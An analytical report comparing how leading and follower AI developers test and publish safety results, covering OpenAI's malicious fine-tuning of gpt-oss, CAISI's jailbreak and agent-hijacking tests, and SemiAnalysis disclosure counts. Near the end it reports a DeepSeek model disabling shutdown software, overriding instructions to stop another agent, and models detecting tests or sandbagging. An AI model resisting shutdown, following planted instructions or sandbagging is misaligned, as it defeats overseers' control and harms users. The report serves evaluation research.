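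RAND's result is strong evidence that the usual way of evaluating open-weight models does not fit their risks. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because many open-weight models are too small to be much help with a weapon, even when modified. Their developers could reasonably test less. The missing tests matter most for the few model families that are only months behind those of the leading labs.

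### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, 2025).

gpt-oss had learned to refuse certain unsafe requests, so the researchers began by showing how an adversary could disable this behaviour. They then trained the model in two subjects by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and let the model browse the web while it worked on them. For hacking, they had it write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges.

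The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High level in both subjects. On biology benchmarks, the fine-tuned gpt-oss matched or slightly outperformed the best existing open-weight models. Even before the malicious training, other open-weight models scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of these benchmarks. The researchers concluded that the release might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities".

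OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the model did not reach the High capability threshold even after adversarial fine-tuning. OpenAI also tested whether the model could help improve AI systems, for example by replicating research papers, but the adversarial fine-tuning covered only biology and hacking.

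METR reviewed the method before OpenAI finished its experiments and made 17 recommendations. According to METR (2025), OpenAI reported adopting nine of them and at least partly addressed all six that METR considered most urgent. One was to check results more carefully on ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which the baseline had not yet been beaten, so the High classification could depend on it. OpenAI's model card includes an appendix on the recommendations it accepted and those it turned down.

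OpenAI considered the release acceptable for two reasons. The modified model stayed below a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance, and similar open-weight models were already available. The second reason is weaker because a standard based on existing models can drift. If each new release may be 5% more capable than the best open-weight model before it, ten releases allow an increase of 63% (1.05^10), even though no single developer has taken a large step. Some of the models OpenAI used for comparison came from developers that had published no comparable tests, so OpenAI's decision rested partly on releases by less thorough companies.

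Safeguards added little to OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) notes that OpenAI released the model without tamper-resistant safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter dangerous material from the model's data was ineffective. If the release was acceptable, it was because the model was not capable enough to be dangerous, and that reasoning would not justify releasing a stronger one. Consistent with this, OpenAI did not release the weights of the more capable GPT-5.

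OpenAI was testing its own product, which it wanted to release, but its researchers had better training methods than most attackers would, so their failure to create a more dangerous model is more convincing. They could not test methods that attackers might develop later. Still, the test shows that a developer can investigate the dangers of open weights before release and publish enough for outsiders to criticise. The paper on the method is public, so a follower that wants to do the same does not have to invent its own.

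### What the followers document

FLI's comparison from late 2025 covers five followers. The table shows which dangers their documents for each model address.

| Developer and model | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking | AI research | Deception and manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 | Tests designed by experts, no method published | Automated attacks and finding and exploiting flaws | None reported | None reported |
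| xAI, Grok 4 | Four benchmarks | Two benchmarks | None reported | Benchmarks for deception, sycophancy and persuasion |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

xAI reported the most specific tests of the five. It ran Grok 4 on public benchmarks of biological, chemical and hacking knowledge and had it attempt some hacking tasks, using the same version of the model that it released. It also used a virology test that OpenAI and Anthropic used, but only the text and not the images. Much of this measures what the model knows. The leading labs add longer tasks, on which a model has to combine its knowledge with planning and the use of tools. FLI also found nothing in xAI's model card that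 placed Grok 4 at a level in a safety framework.

Meta's account of Llama 4 is vaguer. Meta tested whether the model could help attackers plan or carry out attacks with chemical, biological and similar weapons, but did not publish the questions, the scores or the standard for passing. For hacking, it described how it identified the threats and built the challenges. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta published no assessment of these open-weight models against its own framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

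Meta later decided to keep Muse Spark closed, which reduces what it has to test because customers cannot fine-tune the model freely. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with describing threats in more detail in its framework and with paying outsiders to report flaws related to catastrophic risks.

DeepSeek gave a fuller account of R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on the model with a safety report attached. By then the weights had been public for eight months. DeepSeek's staff tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and on their own set of harmful questions, in dozens of languages and against jailbreaks. They rated its safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with the filtering system DeepSeek uses on its own service. They acknowledged that further fine-tuning could weaken the model's protections.

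The *Nature* report shows that DeepSeek tests for safety and is willing to publish the results, including unflattering ones. But its tests mainly measure how readily R1 gives harmful answers. They do not establish how much a fine-tuned R1 could help someone make a weapon, which OpenAI tried to determine for gpt-oss. The better rating also depends on a filter that anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out.

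Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a more recent and more capable model. According to the launch post on Moonshot's Kimi website, K3 became available as a service on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July and to publish more details of its evaluations in a technical report. Moonshot could have used the gap of up to 11 days as a staged release, but it announced the deadline for the weights on the first day, before it could have learned anything from the public's use of the model.

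Moonshot measured one ability that leading labs treat as a possible danger. It gave K3 up to 24 hours to speed up kernels, the low-level programs that carry out an AI model's calculations on a chip. K3 performed about as well as Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel work late in the model's development. Moonshot presents its result as a coding achievement, whereas Anthropic included a kernel task in its tests of whether Sonnet 4.5 could automate AI research and used the results in a decision about safeguards.

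This shows that a follower can have both the skill and the computing power to run a demanding evaluation. Kernels are a small part of AI research, so the result doesn't show that K3 is close to automating it. To serve as a safety test, such a measurement needs a threshold and a decision that depends on whether the model crosses it.

Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Mistral offered a framework for moderating what users type into its models, but no further testing of capabilities. A year later, FLI criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of advanced AI.

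The evidence on Alibaba and Z.ai is less clear. FLI credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, and with having safety staff both in the team that builds Qwen and in the wider company. Based on what Z.ai disclosed publicly or to FLI, FLI recorded that the company ran its final safety tests on the version of GLM-4.6 it released. But neither company had documented tests of whether the models FLI examined could help with biological weapons or hacking.

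Outsiders have begun to fill this gap by testing models after release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology once its weights were public, and found it only a few months behind closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By then, Z.ai could no longer withhold the weights, though governments and users could still take the result as a warning.

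### Testing by others in China

China also has third-party organisations that test models. Of these, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, is the most active with companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai signed its safety commitments. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes CAICT's work.

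In July 2025, CAICT published results from safety and security tests of the coding abilities of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. It did not name the models behind most of its results, so customers could not use them to avoid the worst models, and developers had little reason to be embarrassed by them.

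CAICT has found weaknesses in Chinese models. With Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, it examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before it answers, and found that 6% of these reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful content rose by 200% when testers tried to lead it astray. Most of this work concerns harmful content and insecure software. It is useful, but a model could pass these tests and still be able to help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

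For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. A company that finishes a model in March can release it without waiting for the tests. Because registration is voluntary, the tests can give companies a reason to improve, but CAICT has no evident power to hold back a release. It might have informal influence through the industry ministry that oversees it, though nothing in the design of the tests suggests this.

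Shanghai AI Laboratory's testing has come closer to that of leading labs. In July 2025, it published a technical report that applied its framework's yellow and red lines to recent Chinese and American models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, automated AI research and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or AI research. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Its partner on the framework, Concordia AI, has tracked similar risks across models from Chinese and Western developers since late 2025.

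This work shows that Chinese researchers have the expertise to test for catastrophic risks, and that a lack of methods does not explain why company documents don't include such tests. But both organisations test models that are already available. The framework calls for halting the development or deployment of a model that crosses a red line, but companies don't have to follow it.

In China, many companies that offer generative AI to the public must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities, which can delay a launch. Özcan and colleagues describe the underlying rules as concerned mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. In an interview that ChinAI highlights, the law professor Zhang Linghan explained that China's rules for frontier AI rely mostly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government, and don't require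 regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

American open-weight developers may face no stricter check than Chinese ones. In August 2026, MacCarthy wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration's voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight models, whether from China or from American companies such as Meta and Reflection AI. If reviewers find a problem after release, the developer of a closed model can still strengthen its filters or withdraw it, but an open-weight model has to be reviewed before release for the findings to have that effect.

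## How often and how early safety results are published

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported on safety disclosures for 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese AI developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to The Indian Express, which drew on a Reuters story, SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 of the models (3.6%). For nine models (1.1% of the 857), the result had been published by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no disclosure at all for 813 models.

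In *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article for a Russian security news site, Antipov (2026) reports that 16 models got their safety results after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a longest delay of 349. The figures don't quite add up. Nine and 16 account for only 25 of the 31, so six have no stated date, and another 13 of the 857 models are in neither the group with results nor the group without. The 13 might be models whose documents discuss safety only in general terms, but that is a guess.

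Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results. The researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models, and recorded when each became public, its licence and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful outputs, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count a company's statement that it had trained the model to be safe or had evaluated it.

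The definition is also lenient because it counts a score for toxic language as much as a test of help with biological weapons. Antipov reports that only four of the nine documents available by launch covered how safely the model behaves, and only three covered hacking or biological capabilities.

### What the percentages leave out

The 857 releases include different sizes and variants of the same model, and SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship's result to the model's other versions. This rule makes sense because further training can weaken a model's safeguards and a small version may refuse less than a large one. But it makes the percentages depend heavily on how many versions a company releases.

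SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the companies' percentages to rank their safety, according to Arab48, because companies name and divide their versions differently. For example, two hypothetical developers might each release four flagship models in a year. The first publishes full safety results for all four, but also releases nine other versions of each flagship, some for smaller computers and some for particular tasks, without separate results. It has documented four of its 40 releases, or 10%. The second releases only its four flagships and documents two of them, so its share is higher, at 50%, even though it documented fewer flagships.

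The problem affects the 3.6% figure more than the figure for results available by launch. On the generous assumption that each of the 31 results belongs to a different flagship, they would cover half of all flagships if the nine companies had released 62, or about seven each in nearly six years. That is plausible, so coverage of the most important models could be reasonable despite the 3.6% figure. The nine results available by launch would cover half only if the companies had released 18 flagships, or two each since 2021. Z.ai alone released two in less than two months, GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. These companies therefore rarely published safety results in time for launch, whichever denominator is used.

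The long period could also lower the shares, because it includes 2021, two years before any company had a safety framework. But Antipov reports that 93% of the reasoning models in the sample, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, also had no published result. Developers began releasing these models only in late 2024, so old releases can't explain that figure, though the way variants were counted still could.

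The count includes no American companies. OpenAI and Google also release small versions of their models, so the same method would lower their shares too, by an unknown amount. Comparing 3.6% with an assumed 100% for the leading labs would therefore be a mistake.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering hacking, biological risks and loss of control. The number of undocumented variants doesn't affect this finding, because a single model with all three would have refuted it. Leading labs have published tests in all three areas, as Anthropic did in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

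A developer must cover all three subjects to meet the standard. Z.ai came closest with GLM-5.3, according to Antipov. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai published the model's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench, two tests of hacking ability. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

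### Flagship against flagship

Comparing one flagship model from each developer is fairer. The first eight models in the table below are the ones the Future of Life Institute compared in late 2025, and GLM-5.3 is included to show what Z.ai did later. For each model, the table gives the dates of the public launch and of the first document with safety results.

| Developer | Model | Launch | First safety results | Delay in days | Dangers covered |
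|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 0 | Biology, hacking, AI research, misalignment |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, deception |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Biology, hacking and AI research, with details in later documents |
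| Meta | Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 5 April 2025 | 0 | Biology, chemistry and hacking named, without scores |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 | Biology, chemistry, hacking, deception |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 17 September 2025 | 240 | Harmful answers and jailbreaks only |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | No dangerous-capability results found | – | None |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | No dangerous-capability results found | – | None |
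| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 0 | Hacking |

The table supports a narrower version of the premise than the 1.1% figure suggests. The leading labs published more, and two of the three published on launch day, but Google DeepMind took three weeks. xAI published late but eventually covered more dangers than Meta, which published on time. On a generous reading, Grok 4's card touches on all three of SemiAnalysis's subjects, since deception is relevant to loss of control.

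The delay also doesn't show how long each company had to write its document. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on Chinese labs, estimates that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. It suggests that Chinese labs work on raising their benchmark scores during the time American labs spend on testing, and that xAI is probably closer to the Chinese labs. If so, a follower would have to postpone its launch to have a long system card ready that day, whereas a leading lab would not.

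This is one commentator's estimate of events inside companies, but it points to a weakness in measuring from launch day. A leading lab's staff may use a powerful model for months before the public knows about it, and nobody outside the company has a system card during that time. A model that could act outside human control would be dangerous even before launch. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before its staff used a model widely.

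### The lapses of 2025

In spring 2025, two leading labs and one follower released major models within three weeks of each other, and none published complete safety results at launch.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card. It described the launch as experimental and said it had already tested the model's safety. The card appeared about three weeks later, when anyone could already use the model, and was short, with little on dangerous capabilities. Google was in effect asking the public to trust tests it had not shown, as are the Chinese developers that have published no results.

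Meta published a model card with Llama 4 on 5 April, but the card gave no scores for the most dangerous capabilities (see the earlier comparison of testing). The release would still count as a success if we only counted published cards.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not a frontier model. This was a reasonable argument if GPT-4.1 added no dangerous capability beyond those of models OpenAI had already tested, but OpenAI made that judgement itself, and outsiders had no card with which to check it. A company that decides which of its models deserve a card can make its own record look complete, whereas SemiAnalysis's method of counting every variant makes companies look worse.

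xAI followed in July. It launched Grok 4 as one of the most capable models in the world and published nothing about its safety tests for six weeks. The card finally came out on 20 August, the same day as the final version of xAI's safety framework.

The companies have since changed their habits to different degrees:

- Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro when it launched the model in November 2025.
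- OpenAI opened a web page in May 2025 with safety scores for several of its models, including GPT-4.1. The page covered matters such as harmful content and jailbreaks, and did not replace tests for dangerous capabilities. GPT-5 had a full system card from the first day.
- xAI published a card for Grok 4.1 on launch day in November 2025. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found large gaps in its testing the following summer.
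- Meta has published more about the threats it considers, and kept its next flagship, Muse Spark, closed.

For these four, the content of safety results is now a bigger problem than late publication. The Chinese developers were further behind. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute still found "major gaps in risk-assessment disclosure" at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, as well as at Meta and xAI, though it noted some promising steps.

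### A wider measure of openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), measures what companies disclose about their models in general. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving a point for each indicator a company's disclosures satisfied. The indicators cover how a company built its flagship model (including the data and computing power it used), the model's capabilities and risks, and how people use it after release.

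Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* includes a question about where DeepSeek's training data came from. DeepSeek had disclosed that the data in the last stage of pre-training came from crawling the web, and that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The assessors noted that this explained how the company acquired data for its V3 model but did not distinguish data DeepSeek crawled itself from existing datasets.

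Among the companies compared here, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18 and xAI 14. The three leaders average about 41 and the five followers about 24. The leaders also score higher in the Future of Life Institute's grades, but the gap here is smaller, and DeepSeek is only three points behind OpenAI.

DeepSeek does much better on the index than on risk assessment, where it received an F, because it publishes detailed technical papers on how it builds its models. Such papers help other researchers reproduce or study a model, but a government can't learn from them whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. IBM had the highest score, 95, although its models are far less capable than those of the leading labs. The index is therefore poor evidence on whether followers take less care over catastrophic risks, though it does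 undermine the idea that they are simply secretive.

Meta and Mistral, both known for releasing open weights, scored 60 and 55 for transparency in the 2024 edition, above all three leading labs. In the 2025 edition, both fell below the leading labs, though new indicators may account for part of the drop in their scores.

### Why a company might test and say nothing

A safety document published on launch day is good evidence that the company had some results before it released the model. It doesn't show that the tests were good or that a bad result would have stopped the launch. A document published six weeks later is weaker evidence, because the company might have run the tests after the launch. For an open-weight model, the more important deadline is the release of the weights. Z.ai delayed that release for GLM-5.3.

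Chinese developers that publish nothing have often still run the tests their regulators require. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says some companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while officials worked out the first approvals. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, he says most of the effort now goes into political and social content, so these tests offer little reassurance about catastrophic risks. Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, the French version of the Reuters story, also stresses that SemiAnalysis measured public disclosure, not internal testing.

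According to Arab48, DeepSeek states in a public document on how it trains its models that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks and is developing internal systems for managing risk. SemiAnalysis would not count this as a published safety result, because it gives no result for a named model. The CAICT results that ChinAI described were largely anonymous, so the developers could have known their models' scores while their customers did not.

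Companies have several possible reasons not to publish safety results. Publishing takes staff time, and a company that releases a model within days of finishing it has little to spare. Details of a biological test could help an attacker, which is why leading labs also leave some out, but a company can withhold the questions and still publish its conclusion. A company also gains little by publishing results its customers don't ask for. Legal duties differ as well. California passed a transparency law for frontier developers in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines its implementation. By contrast, SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities.

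Fear of embarrassment is another reason to withhold safety results. DeepSeek's technical papers report that jailbreaks succeeded against its model up to three times as often as against models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes the figure as "buried" in the papers and uses it as evidence against China's claim to lead on safety. The criticism may be fair, but a company that kept such a figure private would give its critics less to quote. An open-weight developer has even more to lose from publishing a worrying result, because people would ask why it had released the weights.

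If companies publish only favorable safety results, a model with no published results is more likely to be dangerous than the average model. Suppose that 25 of 100 models have some dangerous ability, and that developers test 40 of the 100. They find the ability in ten and publish results only for the other 30. The 70 models without published results include those ten and 60 untested models, of which 15 are also dangerous. The dangerous share of the 70 is therefore 25 in 70, or 36%, compared with 25% of all models. An outsider who assumed that none of the 70 had been tested would underestimate the danger.

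## How readily the models help with harmful requests

Outsiders can test a company's safeguards even if the company publishes nothing about them. Once a model is available, they can send it harmful requests and count how often it helps. The count is only indirect evidence of how much care the company took, but it shows how much help a malicious user could get.

### Direct requests, jailbreaks and hijacking

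In the simplest test, testers send a model undisguised requests that it should refuse and measure how often it complies. The hacking set in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains 30 requests on subjects such as planning an attack, writing malicious code and evading common defences. Security staff and criminals ask for many of the same things, but each request in the set states a malicious or unauthorised purpose, so testers can count every helpful answer as a failure.

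A jailbreak test presents the same requests in a form meant to get past the model's refusals. CAISI tries 30 publicly known jailbreaks and reports the one that works best on each model. This is fairer than using a single jailbreak on every model, since only some companies may have trained their models against it. A model that stops refusing may still write nothing useful, so CAISI also measures how much relevant detail the answers contain. Its biology test doesn't check whether the details are correct, so a model can look dangerous for giving a long answer that would fail in a laboratory.

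CAISI defines hijacking as an attack in which someone puts malicious instructions into material that an AI agent may read while it works, such as an email or a website. The user has asked for nothing harmful and is often the victim, since the agent might send the user's passwords to the attacker. CAISI tests for this by planting instructions in a simulated office's emails, calendar entries and documents and recording whether the agent carries them out. Hijacking matters less to the argument about catastrophic risk than compliance with harmful requests, because a model would help someone make a weapon by complying with that person's requests.

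### Testing the weights or the service

Testers who download a model's weights can measure the effect of its refusal training, but not the effect of any filters the company runs on its own service.

CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without adding filters, because anyone who hosts the model privately would get it that way. It tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards through a hosted service, with the filters that public users get. CAISI therefore compared Z.ai's refusal training alone with the American companies' refusal training and filters combined. It warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards. CAISI also ran DeepSeek's weights locally in its 2025 tests, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In its own report on R1, DeepSeek had rated the model safer with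 the company's filter than without it.

Whether this comparison is fair depends on its purpose. A business that plans to use Z.ai's hosted service needs tests of that service, while a government worried about attackers needs tests of the weights, because attackers can choose whichever version helps them most. CAISI's method slightly understates the risk from such attackers, because it left the open-weight models' refusal training in place and an attacker could remove it. But a poor result for the weights alone doesn't prove that a company neglected its safeguards, since it may have put most of its effort into filters for its own service.

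### DeepSeek in 2025

In September 2025, CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that when testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models (R1-0528) responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

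The hijacking test produced a similar ratio. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The American agents followed at most about 8% of the malicious instructions on average, because the R1-0528 agents could not have followed more than 100%, but the ratio alone does not give the actual rate for either group.

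The evaluation had a political purpose as well. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, said in the announcement that the results show "American AI dominates". CAISI therefore had a reason to choose tests on which Chinese models do badly. But small choices of method can't explain a gap of 86 percentage points, and DeepSeek acknowledges in its own papers that jailbreaks worked more often on its model than on its rivals'.

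One of the American models, gpt-oss, also has open weights. If CAISI included it in the 8% figure, then a developer can release open weights that resist a common jailbreak, at least until someone modifies them. DeepSeek's 94% would then be due more to how it trained its model than to its decision to release the weights.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Nine months later, CAISI's results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were much more mixed.

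| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, sent directly and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them, with or without a jailbreak |
| Building exploits as an agent | 10 tasks, with up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Private set of questions, sent directly and with a public jailbreak | Answered more often than American models but less often than other Chinese ones |
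| Hijacking with public attacks | Best of 31 attacks for each of four malicious tasks, hidden in emails, calendar events or documents | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | Automated search for attacks that work on the particular model, repeated five times | Appeared to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than American closed ones |

Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attacker who used one could get less help than by asking directly. CAISI says the model may be more robust to jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. The DeepSeek results are therefore a poor guide to Chinese models in general.

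GLM-5.2 refused most of the testers' malicious questions about hacking, but it built exploits for them, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Ten exploit tasks is a small sample, but a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would have only about a 6% chance of accepting all ten, as GLM-5.2 did (0.75^10). The results probably differ because only the questions stated a harmful purpose, which an attacker can easily leave out. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks if the user avoids saying that they are attacks.

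Z.ai reported no results of its own on these safeguards. The biology results are more worrying for catastrophic risk, because GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models did and gave more detail.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) similarly found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 readily helped with hacking. They gave it tasks based on 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. They also had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, an attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 did much worse than the best American models at both, but its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it assisted "without pushback".

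The institutes published these results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so they probably tested a hosted version of K3. Moonshot could have added filters to that version. If the institutes did use it, the results can't be explained by their having tested the weights without a hosted service's protections.

But the assessment mainly tested ability. The institutes switched off the American models' filters to see how well those models could hack, so it doesn't show whether the public versions would have refused the same tasks. It also doesn't cover K3's answers on biology.

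The Next Web reports that in SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests, while SaferAI recorded no refusals on its hacking tasks. The two results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's exploit tasks, had no stated harmful purpose. A single compliance rate can mislead because it depends on which requests are tested.

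According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company also took more visible precautions, using the two-week delay before releasing the weights to strengthen its safety controls.

Those precautions may not have achieved much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and ran the comparison itself. It also used the same attacks on both companies' models, whereas CAISI chooses the most effective jailbreak for each model, which is a better basis for comparison.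 Even so, a failure rate of at least 64% is a serious weakness in GLM-5.3, however well Claude did.

### Resistance to being shut down

A model can also act dangerously when nobody has asked it to do harm. Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests for this on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes tests of whether an agent built on the model would go beyond a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people.

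The model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several tests, including those on blackmail and access to potentially dangerous tools. But when Fangcun warned it of a coming shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That figure fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

The two percentages describe different failures. In the 2% of cases, the model disobeyed a clear order to leave the shutdown software alone. In the 39%, it had no such order and may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task. Fangcun's researchers favour a similar explanation, writing that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". Adding the instruction can reduce the danger, but the model is unsafe for users who don't know to add it. Even with the instruction, if the 2% rate held in practice and each case were independent, an operator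 who shut down 100 such agents would have about an 87% chance of at least one disabling the software (1 − 0.98^100).

In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with it.

Fangcun tested the model through DeepSeek's public service, so any filters DeepSeek applies there did not prevent these results. Fangcun says it received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. The findings show that V4.1 Flash-1017 has a safety problem and that DeepSeek has made progress on it, but without the same tests on the leading labs' models, they cannot show that DeepSeek is behind those labs.

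### When models recognise a test

Fangcun also cautioned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

Neo Research, an AI safety laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models can recognise safety tests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on its measure of this ability. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the models also adjusted their answers. The problem is not limited to Chinese developers. UK AISI found that all the models it tested, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, could reliably tell its evaluation scenarios from real use when prompted to do so.

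Recognising tests could greatly lower a model's measured compliance rate. Suppose a model recognises half of all tests, and helps with 2% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 20% when it doesn't. Testers would measure a compliance rate of 11%, compared with 20% in ordinary use.

If models behave better when they recognise a test, good results are less trustworthy than bad ones. Recognition can't explain why R1-0528 responded to 94% of malicious requests or why GLM-5.2 accepted every exploit task, and ordinary users might find these models just as permissive, or more so. But it could have lowered the American models' 8% and the 2% in Fangcun's shutdown tests. If American models recognise tests more often than Chinese ones, the true gap between them could be smaller than the measured one.

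Models that recognise they are being tested can also distort the results of ability tests. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models deliberately do badly on these tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging. A developer could then conclude that a model is too weak to need strong safeguards.

There is some evidence that suspecting a test has little effect on how models behave. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* studied models that wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The study altered the reasoning to see whether the answers changed, and also compared answers that naturally followed such remarks with answers given without them. It reports very little effect on behaviour overall, with moderate shifts for some models on particular benchmarks. This makes it less likely that a remark about being tested leads directly to better behaviour. But a model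 could recognise a test without writing that it has, and the study can't rule out that this changes its answers.

### Differences among followers and among leaders

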